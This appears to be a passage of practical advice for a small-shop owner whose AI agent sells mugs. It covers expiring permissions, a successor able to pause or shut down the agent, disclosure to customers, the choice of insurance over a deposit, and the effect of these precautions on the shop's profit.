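The agent's permissions should expire every 30 days, and she should renew them only after reading that month's refunds. When they expire, the shop must also stop taking new orders. Otherwise, if she fell ill, the agent would keep selling mugs it could no longer buy.

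Her brother could be the named successor. He would get an automatic message when the permissions expired, and he would have an account that can pause the shop and shut down the server but can't make payments. They should test this setup together once a year. The shop's page should say that an AI agent answers messages, and give an address that reaches the designer or her brother without going through the agent. This would give her customers most of what a register would, and she can set it up today.

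She should choose insurance over a deposit. A deposit large enough to be useful would take most of the shop's profit, and her $3,000 would cover very little of the cost of a serious injury. Before buying a policy, she should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers false statements and other mistakes by an AI agent.

The agent doesn't need a company or legal standing of its own, because the designer can sign its contracts and answer for its mistakes. She may want to form a company for the shop, as any small business owner might, but she should still carry insurance so that limited liability doesn't leave an injured customer with nothing.

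These precautions would take up much of the shop's profit. If the monthly review takes an hour of her time, worth $25, and insurance costs $50 a month, the profit falls from $100 to $25. At $8 a mug, she would have to sell about nine more mugs a month to get back to $100.
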